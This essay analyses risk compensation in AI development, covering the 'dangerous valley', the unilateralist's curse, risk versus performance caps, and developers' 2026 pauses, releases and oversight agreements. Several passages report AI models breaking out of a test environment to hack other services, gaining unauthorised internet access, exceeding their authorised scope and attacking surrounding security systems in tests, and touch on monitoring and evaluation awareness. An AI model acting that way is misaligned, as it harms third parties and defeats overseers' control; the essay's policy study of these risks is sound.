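A safety improvement can lead to a harmful deployment even if nobody misjudges anything. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from deploying it but not safe enough for society to benefit. This happens because people other than the developer bear much of the damage.

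Suppose a successful deployment is worth 10 to the developer and 30 to society, including the developer. A catastrophe costs the developer 40 and society 970. The developer expects to gain from deployment if the risk is below 20%, but society does only if it is below 3%. A technique that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% brings the system into the valley between these thresholds. The developer now deploys, and society's expected value falls from zero, without deployment, to −70. If the technique had cut the risk to 2%, society's expected gain would have been 10.

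The valley is wider when developers underestimate the risk. A developer that believes the risk is half its true level will deploy at any true risk below 40%. Making it bear all the losses and receive all the benefits would not quite solve the problem, because it would still deploy at true risks between 3% and 6%. Liability can correct a developer's incentives, but the developer also needs accurate information about the risk.

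Guest and colleagues point out that a valley can also exist for regulators and anyone else who influences the decision. It can also appear before deployment, because a sufficiently capable system may be dangerous during training.

### Why the most optimistic developer matters most

The developer that expects the least danger from a system is the most likely to deploy it, so developers' mistakes about the danger may not cancel out. If each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of underestimating the danger enough to deploy a system that should not be deployed, the chance that at least one does so is 67%.

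*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a problem that can arise without greed or rivalry. When several agents care only about the common good and each can take an action that affects everyone, someone acts more often than is best if each relies on its own judgment. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

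Selection also applies to beliefs about a new technique. Even if developers judge its value correctly on average, the one that overrates it most will raise its own performance furthest. The industry's average opinion would therefore understate the danger.

A careful agent can correct for this by asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives an example with 15 agents, each with a 75% chance of judging correctly whether a project is good or harmful. If every agent who thinks the project is good goes ahead, a harmful project has a 99% chance of happening. Rational agents who think it is good go ahead only about 15% of the time, because the others' inaction is evidence against it. By the post's formulas, this cuts the chance that a harmful project happens to 43%, but it also creates an 18% chance that nobody carries out a good one. If the agents vote and follow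 the majority, each mistake has only a 2% chance.

The post also cites research that found firms behaved very rationally in US federal auctions, so companies can learn to allow for this kind of bias. AI developers can't learn from repeated catastrophes in the same way. They also can't tell whether a rival is holding back because it sees a danger or because its system isn't ready, and they may lose the market if they defer to a cautious rival.

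The published version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), proposes discouraging people from acting alone in such cases. This can prevent good actions, because the lone dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle.

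### What better measurement can do

Evaluations can lower a developer's confidence as well as raise it. The developer in the earlier example, with k = 1, believes S is 4 when it is really 2. It chooses a performance of 3, and survival is 22%. If the developer learns the true S from an evaluation, it cuts its performance to 1 and survival rises to 61%. Doubling its safety technology, so that S really was 4, would raise survival only to 47%, because the developer would still choose a performance of 3.

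The same evaluation would have the opposite effect on an overly cautious developer. A developer that believed S was 1 would build nothing, but after learning the true figure it would build a system with a 61% chance of survival. Accurate measurement helps the developer in both cases, but it makes catastrophe less likely only if developers are currently too confident. Trammell suggests evaluations for that situation.

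Failed defences can provide the same kind of warning. One reply to *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gave the example of research on jailbreaks, a very visible problem. If attacks keep succeeding and defences keep failing, this research gives policymakers a reason to be more cautious. Dai's argument is about solving visible problems, so it doesn't count against research that shows they are still unsolved.

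Shared measurements also reduce the selection effect. Suppose five developers with k = 1 estimate S at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, when the true value is 2. If the danger depends only on the most powerful system, the developer with the highest estimate determines the outcome. It chooses a performance of 2, and survival is 37%. If all five accept an accurate measurement, each chooses a performance of 1 and survival is 61%.

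But a shared measurement can be wrong for everyone at once. If all five developers rely on a test that puts S at 4, they all choose a performance of 3 and survival falls to 22%, which is lower than when they disagreed. In this example, agreement improves survival only if the shared estimate is below 3, the most optimistic developer's original estimate. A test that models can recognise could easily give an estimate that is too high, misleading every developer that used it.

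Guest and colleagues recommend outside auditors, who have less reason than the developer to find a system safe. They also want researchers to state whether a technique is likely to keep working on more capable systems. Because even good auditors will make mistakes, they advise developers to keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, for example by running it on their own servers and giving customers access over the internet. A developer can then reverse decisions it based on an overrated technique, provided it discovers the mistake before a catastrophe happens.

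## Release rules and restraint at AI developers

Large AI developers have written rules for when they will train or release a dangerous model. Such a rule can cap risk, allowing the developer to go ahead only if a catastrophe is unlikely enough. Or it can cap performance, keeping the developer below a certain capability however safe the system is. Both rules may allow the same system today, but once safety technology improves, only the cap on risk allows a more capable one.

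### Capping risk and capping performance

Suppose safety technology improves from S = 2 to S = 4 for Trammell's single developer with k = 1. One rule requires a 90% chance of survival. The other caps performance at 0.21, which also gives a 90% chance of survival when S = 2.

| Rule | Performance before and after | Survival before and after | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, then 3 | 61%, then 47% | 1.8 |
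| Survival of at least 90% | 0.21, then 0.42 | 90%, then 90% | 1 |
| Performance of at most 0.21 | 0.21, then 0.21 | 90%, then 95% | 0 |

Under the risk cap, the developer uses the whole safety gain to increase performance, but it is still far safer than it would be with no rule. If its performance ceiling is 1, it reaches that ceiling at S = 9.5, and any later improvement makes it safer.

The risk cap also gives the developer more reason to do safety research. Doubling S raises the developer's expected value from 1.09 to 1.28 under the risk cap, because it is then allowed to build a more capable system. Under the performance cap, the expected value rises only to 1.15. Each advance in safety research therefore improves safety more under a performance cap, but the developer gains less from making it.

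A performance cap protects against mistakes better than the 90% rule does. Suppose S is still 2 but the developer believes it is 4. Under the 90% rule, it chooses a performance of 0.42, thinking the risk is 10% when it is actually 19%. Under the performance cap, the mistake changes neither its performance nor its risk.

### What the published frameworks cap

OpenAI's central rule limits the risk a model may pose, but allows any level of capability if the safeguards are good enough. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, the same standard applies during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI announced this version of the framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025).

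The rule gives no figure for acceptable risk. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the standard is so vague that it is almost meaningless, because it only requires "sufficiently" minimising a risk, however great the danger.

This matters for compensation because a developer that sets its own standard can also relax it. Suppose the developer in the table lowers its required survival from 90% to 85% as S doubles, perhaps because a new technique has made people less worried. Its performance then rises from 0.21 to 0.65 and its risk rises from 10% to 15%, which is an offset rate of 2.

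Anthropic's commitment to delay while it has a significant lead is also a risk cap, because the delay ends once the company has a strong case for safety.

### What developers held back in 2026

A risk cap leads to compensation only if it stops a developer from doing something. In 2024, Trammell guessed that developers were showing little restraint but might show more as systems became more dangerous. Several cases come from the second half of 2026.

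In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case what could resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced further measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

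Separately, OpenAI said on 7 August that it would slow development of Astra, a model it had not yet released, until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

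According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded by 1 September that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later. At first, OpenAI planned to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

A second halt followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model in training used a fault in the network's address system to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

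Anthropic also held back some training. On 31 August, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It later delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) for its next model from November to January. Anthropic said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

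Anthropic is continuing small-scale internal research while it delays pretraining its next AI model, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from its training and inference teams, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. If its safeguards still aren't good enough in January, it plans to wait longer.

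### How much restraint that amounts to

OpenAI's two halts lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of the company's work. Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, which Amodei calls very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily check even these figures. The sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can audit the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

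The same post contains evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger believes the company did postpone something. Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow it down relative to its competitors.

The longest delay in the post came earlier, when Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

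OpenAI also says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Developers may have motives other than fear of catastrophe. Better protection for model weights also keeps competitors from stealing a company's most valuable property, and a developer whose models have just hacked another company has legal and commercial reasons to be careful. The motive makes little difference to the prediction, because a developer that holds back until its security improves can speed up once it does.

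A single delay leaves limited room for compensation. If better safeguards had been ready in November, Anthropic could have started pretraining about six weeks earlier, but it couldn't have gained more than the time it lost to the delay. It could still have planned a riskier model, and later delays may be longer.

Some critics think slowdowns should be much longer. The AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If developers slowed down that much, a safety breakthrough could bring dangerous systems forward by years.

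### When new safeguards are followed by more performance

In its own account, OpenAI links safeguards to faster work. After the July incident, it resumed each part of its research once that part met the new security requirements, starting with safety and alignment work. On 28 August, it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run after putting new requirements in place for it. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements slow releases but give it more confidence to move forward.

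Astra's release followed the same pattern. OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the July incident, Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

These results are evidence that the safeguards improved, but they don't measure the remaining risk. OpenAI warns in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It also tells readers to consider its findings on evaluation awareness.

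OpenAI expects to loosen some of Astra's restrictions. It says the safeguards cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and it plans to widen access to Astra's cyber capabilities for defensive work. Anthropic is also withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse classifiers improve, according to Tech Trenches. In both cases, better safety technology would lead directly to wider deployment, which counts as higher performance.

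The dates don't show whether OpenAI would have released Astra without the new safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing Astra had a 4% chance of causing severe harm without the safeguards and a 1% chance with them. If OpenAI would have released it anyway, the safeguards lowered the risk from 4% to 1%. If OpenAI would have withheld it, they raised the risk from zero to 1%. On these numbers, the safeguards reduced the expected risk if there was more than a 25% chance that OpenAI would have released Astra without them.

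The evidence is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests that it will hold back a model that fails its tests. But it released Astra less than four weeks after warning that the model might be at the Critical level, and a longer delay would have brought more pressure from customers and rivals. If those customers had switched to another company, we would also have to count the risk from that company's models.

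The order of announcements can also be misleading. According to OpenAI's *Safety* news page, the company introduced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on 9 November. Control Room can halt further output from a research run within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI may have been using Control Room before announcing it, so the dates don't show whether the model or the safeguard came first.

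A friendlier reading of all these cases is that the safeguards worked. OpenAI found a danger, slowed down, built protection and then released a product people wanted. Even thezvi, who criticizes Amodei's plans in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. OpenAI also argues that models like Astra can help defenders find security flaws before attackers do.

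This reading is compatible with risk compensation. A risk cap that works perfectly has an offset rate of 1, and society may still be better off because it gets more useful systems at the same risk. The two readings differ on whether the risk stayed the same, which depends on how well OpenAI measured it and whether "sufficiently minimized" meant the same thing in August and September.

A safeguard that needs less compute could also increase performance without changing any release decision. OpenAI now requires extra monitoring when models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. If a better method reduced the share to 5%, 120 units of compute that now support 100 units of research would support 114.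 OpenAI could then do 14% more runs with the same protection for each.

### Limits proposed since October

On 30 November, both companies published proposed rules for every frontier developer. Amodei's essay, a sequel to his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposes a five-part law.

The part of Amodei's proposal closest to a limit on development is a risk cap, which he prefers to a limit on computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block the training or deployment of models that passed one without matching improvements in safety. The essay proposes no values for the thresholds. A developer with better safety technology could go further, as it can under OpenAI's framework, but an outside body would judge whether its safety was good enough.

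Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next generation. The agency could extend it, and safety work would be exempt. Anthropic is testing a voluntary 14-day version.

A waiting period limits how soon better performance becomes available, and better safety technology doesn't shorten the wait unless the rule changes. To see what a waiting period might achieve, suppose that building the next model takes 180 days with the old model's help and 120 days with the new one's.

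| Waiting period | Time to the next model if the new one cuts it to 120 days | Time to the next model if the new one cuts it to 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 30 days |
| 14 days | 125 days | 42 days |
| 75 days | 145 days | 93 days |

The rule slows development most when the new model speeds up research most, which is also when people have the least time to study that model. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt as safety work.

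OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* comes closer to proposing a performance cap. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people because, as NDTV Profit explains, even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough to justify removing the limit.

But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows and as human capabilities increase. The offset then depends on how quickly the limits rise. Suppose the performance cap in the first table rises from 0.21 to 0.30 as S doubles. Survival then rises from 90% to 93%, an offset rate of about 0.4. If the cap doubled along with S, it would have the same effect as the risk cap. If the cap doubled because people became more confident, while actual safety stayed at S = 2, survival would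 fall to 81%.

OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other evaluations. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The company has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, which would give rivals and regulators some idea of how fast it is moving.

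### The White House accord

The main industry-wide agreement of 2026 caps neither risk nor performance. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes the four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity
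- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- a separate, independent committee of the board to review what the other layers find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly about safety standards. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though its text raises the possibility of making the steps law later.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose how much computing power it puts into capability research. Audits may lead companies to do more safety work, but each would still gain as much as before from finishing early. Even if all three labs in Gan's model spent 25% of their compute on safety, the risk of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their research speed. Writing the accord's four layers into law would make them binding, but each company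 would still set its own research speed.

A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't help much if only one lab kept it. If one of three labs cut the share of its compute that goes to capability research from 50% to 10%, its two rivals would cut theirs only to 46%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 68%. If all three cut their shares to 10%, the risk would fall to 52%.

The argument is strongest for audits that only check whether a company follows its own procedures. In Gan's model, labs already know how dangerous their systems are, so an audit can't correct an overconfident developer. A real auditor might find that a safeguard doesn't work, and a board committee might then delay a release. If the companies treated a failed audit as a reason to stop, the accord would work much like a risk cap, with the auditor's standard as the limit. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well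 the oversight works.

Audits could also slow the race if they let companies see each other's progress, because companies can then sometimes keep to a slower pace without a binding rule. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results, so a company that slowed down still couldn't be sure that the others had.

An agreement on speed would also face a legal obstacle, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. Even the regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. Gan thinks the model supports treating agreements on safety or the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim it proves that an exemption would be harmless.
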